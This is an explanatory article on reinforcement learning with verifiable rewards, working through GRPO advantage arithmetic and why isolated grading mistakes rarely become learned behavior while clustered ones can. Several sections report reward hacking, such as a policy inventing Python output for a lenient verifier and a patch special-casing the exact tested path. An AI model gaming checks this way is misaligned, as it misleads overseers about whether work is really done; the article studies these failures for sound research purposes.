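# Why isolated grading mistakes rarely become learned behavior in reinforcement learning

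## How automatic grading trains a model, and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts or write an example solution. The term comes from the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open language model, and DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that RLVR is now the basis for most open reasoning models.

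The scoring program makes mistakes. An answer key may contain a misprint, or a set of software tests may miss a bug, so that a bad response earns the reward or a good one doesn't. When the mistakes on different problems are unrelated, the model rarely learns the behavior they reward, although the mistakes do harm in other ways.

### From a problem to an update

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 in its experiments. The text of the problem is the prompt. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It samples a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its responses to the same prompt can differ. Each sampled response is a rollout. If the policy produces eight rollouts, five might end with 79.637 while three make a decimal error. The verifier,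 here a short program plus the reference answer 79.637, ignores the working and gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

A coding problem goes through the same steps with a different verifier. In SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 software tasks from GitHub, the prompt is an issue (a report of a bug or a missing feature) and the code repository it concerns. The policy acts as an agent that reads files, runs commands and submits a patch. The verifier applies the patch and runs tests that the agent never saw. The reward is 0 unless the tests that exposed the problem now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Collections like this one accept a task if the original code fails its tests and the reference fix passes them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this check shows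 only that at least one fix earns the reward. It doesn't show whether every correct fix earns it, or whether wrong ones do too.

The rewards then have to change the policy. The common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the rollouts for one problem with each other. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

    A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

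where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A rollout that scores above its group's average has a positive advantage, and the update makes its tokens more likely. A rollout below the average has a negative advantage, and its tokens become less likely. Implementations usually limit how far one update can push a probability, and some add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

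If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that update. The policy also never sees the reference answer, which can affect training only through the policy's own rollouts. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply this to false answer keys in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*. If the policy never gives the false answer, the whole group gets zero advantage and the computation is wasted, but if some rollouts do reach it, they get a positive advantage. In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, every wrong label affects the model, even one the model would never have produced.

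### Wrong grades, and whether they come back

A grader can make a false positive, rewarding a wrong response, or a false negative, withholding the reward from a correct one. SWE-Gym contains both. On a task from the data-analysis library pandas, a patch passed every original test although it ignored an option called "into", as Zhang and colleagues showed by running a counterexample. On a task from DVC, a tool for versioning data, the test uses an internal method and flag that do not appear in the issue, so a sound fix with a different internal design fails. To avoid counting such errors, researchers measure the true reward, which is the score a correct verifier would have given. The designers must still choose what counts as correct, since a right answer reached by faulty steps is a false positive if they care about the reasoning.

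What a model can learn from a grading mistake depends a good deal on whether the grader repeats it, both when the same problem comes up again and on other problems.

**Errors that vary between runs.** A flaky grader can score the same patch 1 on one run and 0 on the next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, ran each candidate task's reference patch three times, with different random seeds and shuffled test order. The three runs disagreed on 6.8% of tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, a similar collection. In SWE-Gym, the usual causes were tests that depended on the order of items in a set, randomized hashing or an implicit time-zone conversion. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, found much less flakiness when they reran 1,929 archived gradings of coding agents. Only 2 varied between identical reruns. Another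 23 contradicted the archived verdict in all six reruns on the original machine, for reasons such as a revised test list or a test that needed a web page the rerun could not reach. Some grading errors that look random are therefore quite stable. Li and colleagues shuffled the tests, which may explain part of the gap between the two papers' flakiness rates.

**Errors that persist on one problem.** A wrong answer key causes the same grading error every time. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) describes a review of 720 multiple-choice physics questions from SciKnowEval, a set used in several RLVR projects, in which two language models judged each question independently. The key gave the wrong letter for 26 questions. If the key lists B but the answer is C, every rollout that picks B earns the reward and every rollout that picks C earns nothing, in every epoch (full pass over the problems).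 This error is persistent, but it is also isolated as long as its cause is unrelated to the mistakes on other problems, because learning to pick B on that question doesn't help the policy with the next one.

Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rewarded any response containing the word "python", right or wrong. Its errors therefore clustered around a feature that the policy could produce on any problem. The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its true reward fell to nearly zero. Such clusters also arise by accident. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found that a math checker with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand accepts every answer that is off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more, and rejects all such answers when it is smaller.

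Researchers often classify grading errors differently. Egashira and colleagues divide them into random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic errors, which are a function of the problem and the response. By that definition, a misprinted answer key and a grader that rewards a keyword both produce systematic errors. But all the systematic errors in their experiments were clustered, so their finding that systematic false positives can stall or wreck training does not carry over to isolated misprints.

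### Where one-off mistakes come from, and how common they are

Wrong reference answers are the simplest source of grading mistakes. Besides the 26 wrong letters, the SciKnowEval review led to a rewritten answer option in 64 physics questions and the removal of 106 more. Physics was the worst of the four subjects. *RREDCoT* (2026) describes a manual inspection of a math set called open-rs, which found that nearly all the questions that were labeled "Hard", looked trivial and had no worked solution also had a wrong answer in the key. These questions may have seemed hard to learn because no correct response could score.

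An answer key can also be correct but incomplete. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined models' math answers that earlier researchers had labeled incorrect. In 9.0% of cases, the key omitted valid answers to the problem. They removed these cases and those where a checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer in another form, which together made up 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers.

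Such failed equivalence checks are common in math. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and fed them to four widely used checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of the four, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and a period at the end could be enough. These rates are for constructed answers, and a policy may write such forms much less often. On actual model responses, Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based math checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer but recognize only 86% to 93% of correct answers, so their errors are mostly false negatives. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* documents the opposite weakness in language models used as judges, which certain patterns in a response can lead to accept wrong answers. Few of these failures are isolated in the strict sense.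 An equivalence failure is isolated only if the form the checker rejects is specific to one answer, whereas a stray period can turn up on any problem, and a policy can learn to leave it out.

In coding, grading goes wrong when tests written for one particular fix reject other correct fixes, or when incomplete test suites let bugs through. Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine every assertion in SWE-Gym's tests, and counted an error only when they ran an alternative fix and the tests rejected it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took passing solutions from public training data for coding agents, ran them alongside the reference fixes, and had a language model judge the differences.

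| Training data | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, 2,001 tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Tasks with a test that rejects a correct fix | 55% |
| SWE-Gym, 1,854 distinct passing patches (Zhang and colleagues) | Wrong patches | 26.1% |
| SWE-smith, 873 accepted solutions (Rajan) | Wrong fixes | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym, 485 accepted solutions (Rajan) | Wrong fixes | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces, 384 accepted solutions (Rajan) | Wrong fixes | 2.3% |

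The rows are hard to compare. The wrong patches in SWE-Gym came from a small model and count as wrong because they broke something that had worked before. For SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, Rajan counted only patches that mishandle a case the issue describes. The judgments are also uncertain. Two of the SWE-Gym auditors checked 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed with the flag on 33. The SWE-smith figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviews the evidence, and no person labeled those cases.

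*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that, in its own coding problems, wrong programs that pass weak tests are often real attempts with a bug. One accepted patch in SWE-smith's data loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have, an error that would not help on any other task. Another contained a special case for the exact path that the test checks, a trick a policy could reuse on other tasks. The same weakness in a test suite can therefore produce both isolated and clustered errors.

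Developers remove some of the errors before training. To train a reasoning model, *Magistral* (2025) dropped problems where most sampled answers agreed with each other but contradicted the answer key. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) had a strong model attempt each question. The model reached the keyed answer on the first try for about 80% of questions and within four more tries for another 8%. The rest include both questions with wrong keys and questions too hard for the model. Another common filter discards problems that the policy never solves, and it catches many faulty tests. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 74% of the tasks the model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. But never-solved tasks would hardly train the policy even without the filter, because attempts at them rarely receive different rewards. Flawed tasks that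 survive the filter made up about a fifth of the groups of attempts that did train the policy.

Errors were found in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark from 2021, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a 2023 collection of graded reasoning steps. These figures are still cited but are best treated as historical. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, but that benchmark is used to measure models, and its error rate need not match that of any training set.

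### What a wrong grade can do to the policy

With error rates like these, nearly every sizable RLVR run rewards some wrong responses. This has three kinds of consequences, which discussions of "noisy rewards" tend to conflate.

A *learned behavior* is a change in how the policy responds that also appears on problems it was not trained on. The invented Python output is an example, because each problem in that experiment came up only once and the policy kept inventing output on new ones. Looking for a learned behavior therefore requires testing the policy on new problems.

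A *memorized response* affects only the problem it was learned on. The policy learns to answer B on the physics question with the wrong key, but answers other questions as it would have anyway. Sampling the policy again on the misgraded problem reveals the memorization. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports what looks like the same effect on a larger scale. A Llama model earned almost the same training reward on math problems no matter how many reference answers the researchers had replaced with wrong ones, which means it was fitting the wrong answers. Yet in most of the study's settings, test performance stayed close to that of clean training as long as no more than 30% of the answers were wrong.

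*Slower or weaker learning* means the policy learns less of the intended skill because wrong grades waste rollouts or counteract correct grades. It appears as a gap in true reward between a run with grading errors and an otherwise identical run without them. The training reward does not show this gap because the faulty verifier computes that reward.

Grading mistakes rarely change how the policy responds to problems outside the training set if the mistakes on different problems have unrelated causes and training passes over each problem only a few times. The policy may still memorize some wrong answers, and it may well end up weaker than it would have been with correct grades. Many epochs over the same problems make memorization much more likely. It is harder to check that the causes are unrelated, because mistakes that look unrelated to someone reading the logs can still share a feature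 that the policy can use.

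## What one grading mistake does in one training update

Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts for the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Six end with the right answer, 79.637, and two end with different wrong answers. What the update does to them depends on which ones the verifier accepts. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantage formula becomes very short. If k of the G rollouts in a group earn the reward, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so (leaving out the tiny constant ε)

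    advantage of a rewarded rollout   = +√((G − k) / k)
    advantage of an unrewarded rollout = −√(k / (G − k))

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) proves this as a lemma. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, reach the same formula and point out that it contains only the two counts. The content of a rollout and the policy's confidence do not affect it. With a correct answer key, k is 6, so each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

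### Four misgraded groups

Suppose a typist swaps two digits and the answer key reads 97.637. None of the eight rollouts ends with that number, so every reward is 0. The advantages and the gradient are then zero too, and the update neither reinforces the six right answers nor discourages the two wrong ones. Some training systems discard such groups. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with problems whose rollouts earned different rewards, so the misprint adds sampling time but doesn't take up a place in the batch.

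Now suppose the answer key lists 79.647, the result of forgetting to borrow once in the subtraction. One of the two wrong rollouts made this mistake, so it is the only one marked correct. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The rollout that matches the key gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each of the other seven gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. The update therefore pushes down the probability of all six correct rollouts, with the same weight as for the remaining wrong one.

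A check that is far too lenient might accept all eight rollouts. Every reward is then 1 and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns as little as it did from the unreachable key. In the training log, however, the perfect score makes it look as if the policy has mastered the problem.

The last example is a programming problem with weak tests. Four correct programs and two wrong ones pass, and two fail. The six that pass get +0.58 each, and the two failures get −1.73 each. Two thirds of the upward push still goes to correct programs.

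| Group of eight | Advantages from the faulty verifier | Advantages from a correct verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 2 wrong; no rollout matches the key | all 0 | right +0.58, wrong −1.73 |
| 6 right, 2 wrong; one wrong rollout matches the key | matching rollout +2.65, all others −0.38 | right +0.58, wrong −1.73 |
| 6 right, 2 wrong; the check accepts everything | all 0 | right +0.58, wrong −1.73 |
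| 4 right, 4 wrong; two wrong programs pass | all six that pass +0.58, failures −1.73 | right +1, wrong −1 |

The +2.65 can also go to a right answer for a poor reason. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a checker that compares strings and so rejects 1/e² − 1/6 when the key has the equal expression (6 − e²)/(6e²). If all eight rollouts are right but only one combines the fractions, that one gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. The update then favors a way of writing the answer. (A glitch that inverts every grade in a group has a simpler effect, since it just reverses the sign of every advantage.)

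### Whether the policy can reach the wrong answer

The typist's key and the forgotten-borrow key are both wrong, but only one of them pushed the policy toward a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it cannot. Their formal definition counts a label as inactive only if its probability is exactly zero. Almost every wrong label would then be active, because a language model gives nearly any string some tiny probability. For a single update, a more useful measure is the chance that at least one rollout matches the label. If each of G rollouts matches with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^G. A wrong answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight and 15% of groups of sixteen.

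Yang and colleagues designed their experiments around the same arithmetic. For inactive labels, they used strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active labels, they took wrong answers from the model's own rollouts during training, because they could not rely on a set fixed in advance. With 400 wrong labels that each have a 50% chance of appearing in any one rollout, the probability that every label appears among its eight rollouts is only about 21%. The active labels did more damage than the inactive ones.

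Most accidental errors in an answer key should start out inactive or rare because there are so many possible wrong answers. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from MATH, a standard training set, by the form of the answer and calculated how often a random guess of that form would match the key.

| Form of the answer | Share of problems | Chance that a random guess matches |
|---|---|---|
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 24.4% | 4.76% |
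| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 23.0% | 0.50% |
| Expression | 20.9% | about 0 |
| Larger integer | 16.3% | about 0 |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% | 1.00% |

These rates are for correct keys, but a policy is no more likely to match a random misprint. A policy that works the problem out is probably less likely to match one, because its answers cluster around the results of actual calculations. Multiple-choice questions are an exception. If a policy guesses evenly among four options, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight rollouts will pick the wrongly keyed letter.

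Errors that come from a plausible mistake are also common from the start. Zhu and Kang used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the key and then trained that same model on them. It earned 149% more reward on average than it did with correct keys, because it already tended to give the answers that the false key rewarded. For contrast, they also used random integers from 1 to 1,000, which a model has no particular reason to produce, though a key made up entirely of them still harmed training. A typo in a key is therefore likely to be inactive, while a key written by another language model, or by a person who made a common mistake, may well contain the same mistakes the policy makes.

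Code is somewhat different because tests have no single false answer for the policy to match. A gap in the tests produces a false positive only when the policy writes a bug that the tests miss, so gaps that miss common bugs matter most. Tests that are too strict can have the same effect as the typist's key. In the DVC task from SWE-Gym, for example, the test calls an internal method that hardly any rollout will guess, so the whole group scores 0.

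### Why a lone success gets the largest push

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so when only one of eight rollouts is rewarded, its positive advantage is seven times the size of each unrewarded rollout's negative one.

| Rewarded rollouts out of eight | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each rewarded rollout | +2.65 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.38 |
| Advantage of each unrewarded rollout | −0.38 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.65 |
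| Total for the rewarded rollouts | 2.65 | 3.46 | 4.00 | 3.46 | 2.65 |

The effect is stronger in larger groups, where a lone success among sixteen gets +3.87. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) describes GRPO as a weighting scheme that reinforces successes strongly when the policy rarely succeeds and penalizes failures strongly when it usually does. This is sensible when the grades are correct, because a rare right answer to a hard problem is worth learning from. But the formula uses only the counts of successes and failures, so a wrong answer that matches a wrong key gets the same +2.65 as a right answer would in a group of eight.

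A rare wrong answer gets a large push when it appears, but much less reinforcement overall than a common one. If each rollout has a 1% chance of matching the wrong key, the matching rollouts get a total advantage of only about 0.2 per group, averaged over many groups of eight. At a 50% chance, the average is about 3.7.

A lone success also gives little evidence of what earned the reward. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* shows that the part of the update that comes from successes then depends on a single response, with no others to average it with. In the subtraction example, the update reinforces the forgotten borrow along with whatever else was peculiar to that rollout, such as its wording or the order of its steps. The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a short rewarded guess is reinforced more than a token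 in a long derivation would be.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these large pushes do harm by giving every rewarded rollout the same advantage, however rare success was in its group. They were concerned with lucky guesses at correct answers, not wrong answer keys. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.6% on eight math benchmarks, against 34.2% with GRPO. It gained mostly on benchmarks with few possible answers and lost three points on MATH-500. This is weak evidence that the large pushes do harm, because DAPO keeps the count-based advantage and reached 36.3% in the same comparison.

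MaxRL, a related method, favors rare successes even more than GRPO does. It gives each success an advantage of (G − k)/k, without the square root, so a lone success among eight attempts gets 7 where GRPO gives 2.65. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford student project by Budianu and Bejar, replayed a small model's attempts at arithmetic puzzles and flipped grades at random, at rates of up to 20%. False positives received up to 42% of the gradient weight. GRPO should be less affected by the same mistake because of its square root.

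Even a large push toward an answer often fails to teach it to the model. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examined math problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. Among those that earned at least some reward during training, roughly half stayed below 10% to the end. These problems still did not improve when each group was controlled to contain exactly one correct rollout and seven incorrect ones, which gave the correct rollout a push of +2.65 every time. This test used right answers, and nobody ran it with wrong ones. But if repeated pushes of +2.65 so often fail to establish a right answer, it would be surprising if one such push usually established a wrong one.

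### What clipping and the KL penalty do to the push

GRPO often takes several gradient steps on the same rollouts, and clipping limits how far those steps can go. For each token, the algorithm divides the current probability by the probability at the time of sampling. Once this ratio has moved more than a set amount, usually 0.2, from 1 in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the gradient. *DAPO* gives two examples for tokens with a positive advantage. A token that started at a probability of 0.01 stops contributing once it passes 0.012. For a token that started at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase.

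Clipping therefore acts mainly on the unusual tokens in a response. If the policy writes the wrong digit in 79.647 a tenth of the time, clipping stops that token from pushing its own probability above 12%, but restricts the ordinary tokens around it much less. Updates from other rollouts can still raise the digit's probability further. Clipping also does not reduce the advantage. As Wang and colleagues note, the ratio is about 1 on the first step after sampling, so the full +2.65 goes into the gradient. Clipping would have almost no effect in a run that takes only one step per batch.

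Some newer methods loosen this restraint to help rare but useful tokens. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28, which lets the token at 0.01 rise to 0.0128. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) limits the absolute change in probability instead of the ratio. With a limit of 0.1, for example, the same token could rise to 0.11. Both changes give rare wrong tokens as much extra room to rise as rare right ones.

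The KL penalty acts on the whole policy by subtracting from the objective a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training. At the start the two are identical and the penalty has no gradient, so it cannot weaken the first push toward a wrong answer. It gets stronger as the policy drifts, so it mostly counters pushes that accumulate. In a group where all the advantages are zero, only the penalty can produce a gradient. The multiple is often tiny (Wang and colleagues used 0.001), and *DAPO* drops the penalty altogether on the grounds that reasoning models have to move far from their starting point.

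Neither clipping nor the KL penalty seems to determine whether a rare success becomes learned behavior. Chen and colleagues raised the clipping limit in one run and removed the KL penalty in another, and the problems that had been hard to learn remained just as hard.

### What else the update changes

A language model does not store each answer separately. The same parameters produce every response, so an update that raises one response also moves others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for the effect. If the policy trains on response y to problem x, the change in the log-probability of another response y′ to a problem x′ is approximately

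    Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · K · A

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the two responses' gradients. K is large and positive when the same parameter changes would make both responses more likely, near zero when the responses depend on unrelated changes, and negative when a change that helps one hurts the other. The approximation holds for small learning rates.

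The effect is likely to be strongest within the group. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) computed K for pairs of correct solutions to the same math problem. Solutions that used the same method tended to rise and fall together, while those that used different methods had weak or negative links. A wrong rollout can also share most of its steps with the right ones. In the decimal sum, the forgotten-borrow response has almost all the same steps as the correct responses.

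If the eight responses also have similar gradients, much of the push cancels out. For simplicity, suppose all eight gradients have length 1 and any two have a dot product of c. Together, the eight advantages then give the matching wrong answer a net push of 2.65 × (1 − c) and each of the others −0.38 × (1 − c). With c = 0.9, these are +0.26 and −0.04. The advantages sum to zero, so whatever the eight responses have in common, such as the method and the layout, gets no net push. The remaining push acts on what sets the rewarded response apart, which here is the missing borrow and some incidental differences in wording.

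That remainder can also affect other problems, and the effect isn't always too small to matter. By the same formula, one update that rewards a forgotten borrow should make the slip slightly more likely on other decimal subtractions and barely affect a proof about triangles. Nguyen and colleagues measured this kind of spillover in ordinary training, without deliberate grading errors. They saved four responses from the original model for each training problem and tracked how later updates changed the probabilities of those responses. The changes on problems outside the current batch grew as training went on, and the saved correct solutions became less likely overall.

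How much a rewarded mistake affects other responses depends on what it has in common with them. Chen and colleagues compared gradients between problems, using only rollouts with correct final answers. Easy problems had very similar gradients. The stubborn problems had gradients with little similarity to those of the rest of the training set or even to each other, and the reasoning behind their correct answers was often incoherent. A wrong answer that matches a misprint by luck may well resemble these cases, because it has no sound method behind it that other problems could use. The forgotten borrow is more worrying, because it is a definite procedure that works the same way on any subtraction.

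Updates on correctly graded problems also spill over to the misgraded one. Yang and colleagues found that these updates can make the right answer to a problem with a wrong key more likely, even though that answer never earns a reward. For the decimal sum, each correctly graded subtraction elsewhere in the batch makes borrowing a little more reliable, which works against the +2.65 for leaving it out.

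## Why unrelated mistakes do not add up to a behavior

A wrong grade can push the policy toward a wrong answer, and the same update also affects its answers to other problems to some extent. This effect can become a learned behavior only if updates from the thousands of other training problems, which change the same parameters, don't cancel it. A model with a single parameter is enough to show how these updates add up.

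### The gradient as an average of covariances

Suppose a single parameter, θ, controls a habit that the policy could use on any problem, such as rounding intermediate results. Raising θ multiplies the odds of rounding by the same factor on every prompt and changes nothing else about the responses. Let b be 1 if a response rounds and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the current probability of rounding on that prompt. The derivative of the response's log-probability with respect to θ is then b − p.

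Training follows the gradient of the expected reward R. This gradient multiplies the derivative by the reward r, then averages over the responses to each problem and over all N problems:

    dR/dθ = (1/N) Σ_i E_i[r · (b − p_i)] = (1/N) Σ_i Cov_i(r, b)

The last step holds because b − p averages to zero on each problem. The gradient for the habit is thus the average, over problems, of the covariance between earning the reward and rounding. When both are yes-or-no quantities, the covariance on one problem is

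    Cov(r, b) = p(1 − p) × [P(reward | rounds) − P(reward | doesn't round)]

Rewarding every response to a problem equally therefore has no effect on θ. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that, for the same reason, an algorithm can subtract a baseline from the rewards without biasing the gradient, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response.

Similar formulas hold with fewer restrictions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In a simulation small enough to enumerate every response, one update changes a trait's average level by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each response's probability. For GRPO, *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) shows that the average of one trait of correct responses changes by approximately the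 learning rate times the trait's covariance with the advantage.

Now split the reward into the true reward r* and an error e, which is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct grade:

    dR/dθ = average of Cov(r*, b) over all problems + (1/N) × sum of Cov(e, b) over misgraded problems

Two binary variables have a covariance of at most 1/4, which they reach when they always agree and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. In a set of 10,000 problems, a single problem that produces false positives therefore contributes at most 0.25/10,000 = 0.000025 to the gradient. A problem with a wrong answer key can contribute twice as much, because the key rejects right answers and accepts a wrong one, so e takes three values instead of two. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the sizes of the individual pushes, but each problem's share is still bounded.

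### Two hundred mistakes in ten thousand problems

Suppose that the verifier misgrades 200 of the 10,000 problems, that the policy rounds in 20% of its responses to every problem, and that each mistake has a covariance with rounding of either +0.1 or −0.1. This is a strong link, because with false positives alone, the chance of a wrongly given reward must differ by about 62 percentage points between responses that round and responses that don't. The covariance is positive if the wrong key lists the answer that rounding produces, and negative if the policy reaches the listed answer only by combining exact arithmetic with some other error.

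If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel. The sum of 200 independent terms of size 0.1 typically has a magnitude of about 0.1 × √200 ≈ 1.4, and dividing by 10,000 gives a gradient of about 0.00014. If all 200 signs agree, the sum is 20 and the gradient is 0.002, about fourteen times as large.

The correctly graded problems also affect whether the model learns to round. If rounding lowers the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points, its covariance with the reward on each of these problems is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.016. Together, the 9,800 correctly graded problems contribute −0.0157 to the average across all problems.

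| Source | Push on the habit |
|---|---|
| One problem with false positives, at most | ±0.000025 |
| 200 mistakes with unrelated signs, typical size | ±0.00014 |
| 200 mistakes with the same sign | +0.002 |
| 9,800 correctly graded problems, if the habit costs 10 points of accuracy | −0.0157 |

The penalty is about 110 times the typical push from mistakes with unrelated signs and 8 times the push from mistakes with the same sign. Mistakes with unrelated signs could outweigh the penalty only if rounding lowered accuracy by less than about 0.1 percentage points, while mistakes with the same sign could sustain a habit that lowers accuracy by up to 1.3 points.

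These numbers are illustrative calculations. They assume that one parameter controls the habit equally on all prompts, that all mistakes have the same strength, and that their signs are as independent as coin flips. They also use exact averages over responses and omit GRPO's normalization and clipping. The square-root scaling should carry over to other settings. At a fixed error rate, the push from unrelated mistakes shrinks as the training set grows, while the push from mistakes with a common sign stays the same. With a 2% error rate, unrelated mistakes typically give a push of 0.0005 in 800 problems and less than 0.00005 in 100,000 problems.

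The policy has many possible habits, so the mistakes will favor some of them by chance. Among a million unrelated habits, the luckiest should get about five times the typical push, or 0.0007. That is still far below the penalty for a habit that loses 10 points. A harmless habit, such as preferring one phrase over another, has no such penalty and could drift in either direction, so the argument is much stronger for harmful behaviors than for quirks of style.

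### Which features the policy can use

The calculation changes if the policy can distinguish the problems that the verifier misgrades. Suppose that the 200 misgraded problems are all unit conversions, that no other problems are, and that rounding earns the reward on each of them. A second parameter might raise the odds of rounding only on unit conversions. Its gradient is the same average of covariances, but the other problems contribute zero because the parameter doesn't affect the responses to them. The gradient is therefore +0.002, with no opposing contribution from correctly graded problems, and the policy can learn to round on unit conversions while calculating exactly everywhere else.

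The habit can grow even if some correctly graded problems share the feature. Each misgraded problem contributes +0.1 to the sum and each correctly graded unit conversion contributes −0.016, so the habit grows as long as fewer than 1,250 correctly graded problems share the feature. In this example, it is enough for about one in seven of the problems with the feature to be misgraded. If the policy instead recognizes a single problem by its exact wording, no other problem counteracts the wrong answer, but the policy only memorizes a response to that problem.

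A policy can learn a behavior from a cluster of mistakes and apply it to new problems only if the mistakes share a prompt feature it can recognize, or if the behavior is rewarded on all prompts alike. The policy must also be able to produce the rewarded response. It cannot do so when a flaky test's result depends only on the order in which the tests run, because nothing in the patch can influence that order. Gupta and Joshi found the same division across the studies they surveyed, with systematic errors behaving much like noise when the policy could not turn them into a reward.

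Some features are easy to describe but hard to produce on purpose. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that accepted any answer, right or wrong, if the response's length fell within a certain interval. In most settings, the share of wrong responses that earned the reward stayed below 0.3 throughout training, and the policy learned the arithmetic with some delay. The policy exploited the interval more when it was wide or near a length of 300, about where responses settle in normal training.

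In the same experiments, Egashira and colleagues tested how the true reward restrains a rewarded habit. They chose 51 three-word phrases that the model already used in 5% to 15% of its responses and trained one model per phrase, with a verifier that accepted every response containing that phrase. For each phrase, they had calculated the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a correct verifier would give to responses containing the phrase. Since advantages average zero within a group, multiplying the conditional advantage by the phrase's frequency gives the covariance between the phrase's presence and the true advantage.

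| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions and never answering. The model trained on "let me verify" stopped using the phrase and solved the problems about as well as a model trained with a correct verifier. More generally, rare phrases that went with wrong answers faded, while common ones came to dominate the model's output.

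The one-parameter model does not predict this fading. A response with "let me verify" always earned the reward, so the phrase had a positive covariance with the training reward, and θ should have risen. But the one-parameter model leaves out all the other parameters. The updates also strengthened ways of working that led to right answers, and the phrase was less common among those responses, so it probably became rarer as they spread. With one run per phrase, this remains a guess, but it suggests that true reward can suppress a habit more strongly than the simple sum implies.

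A trick also has a weaker effect when it is rewarded only some of the time. When the verifier rewarded only half of the wrong responses that contained the word "python", the policy did not exploit the word and learned almost normally. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely as it had at 100%. Based on the covariance formula, this is likely because a policy that already solves well over half of the problems by ordinary arithmetic would lower its reward by switching to a trick that is rewarded half the time.

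### Earlier work on wrong labels

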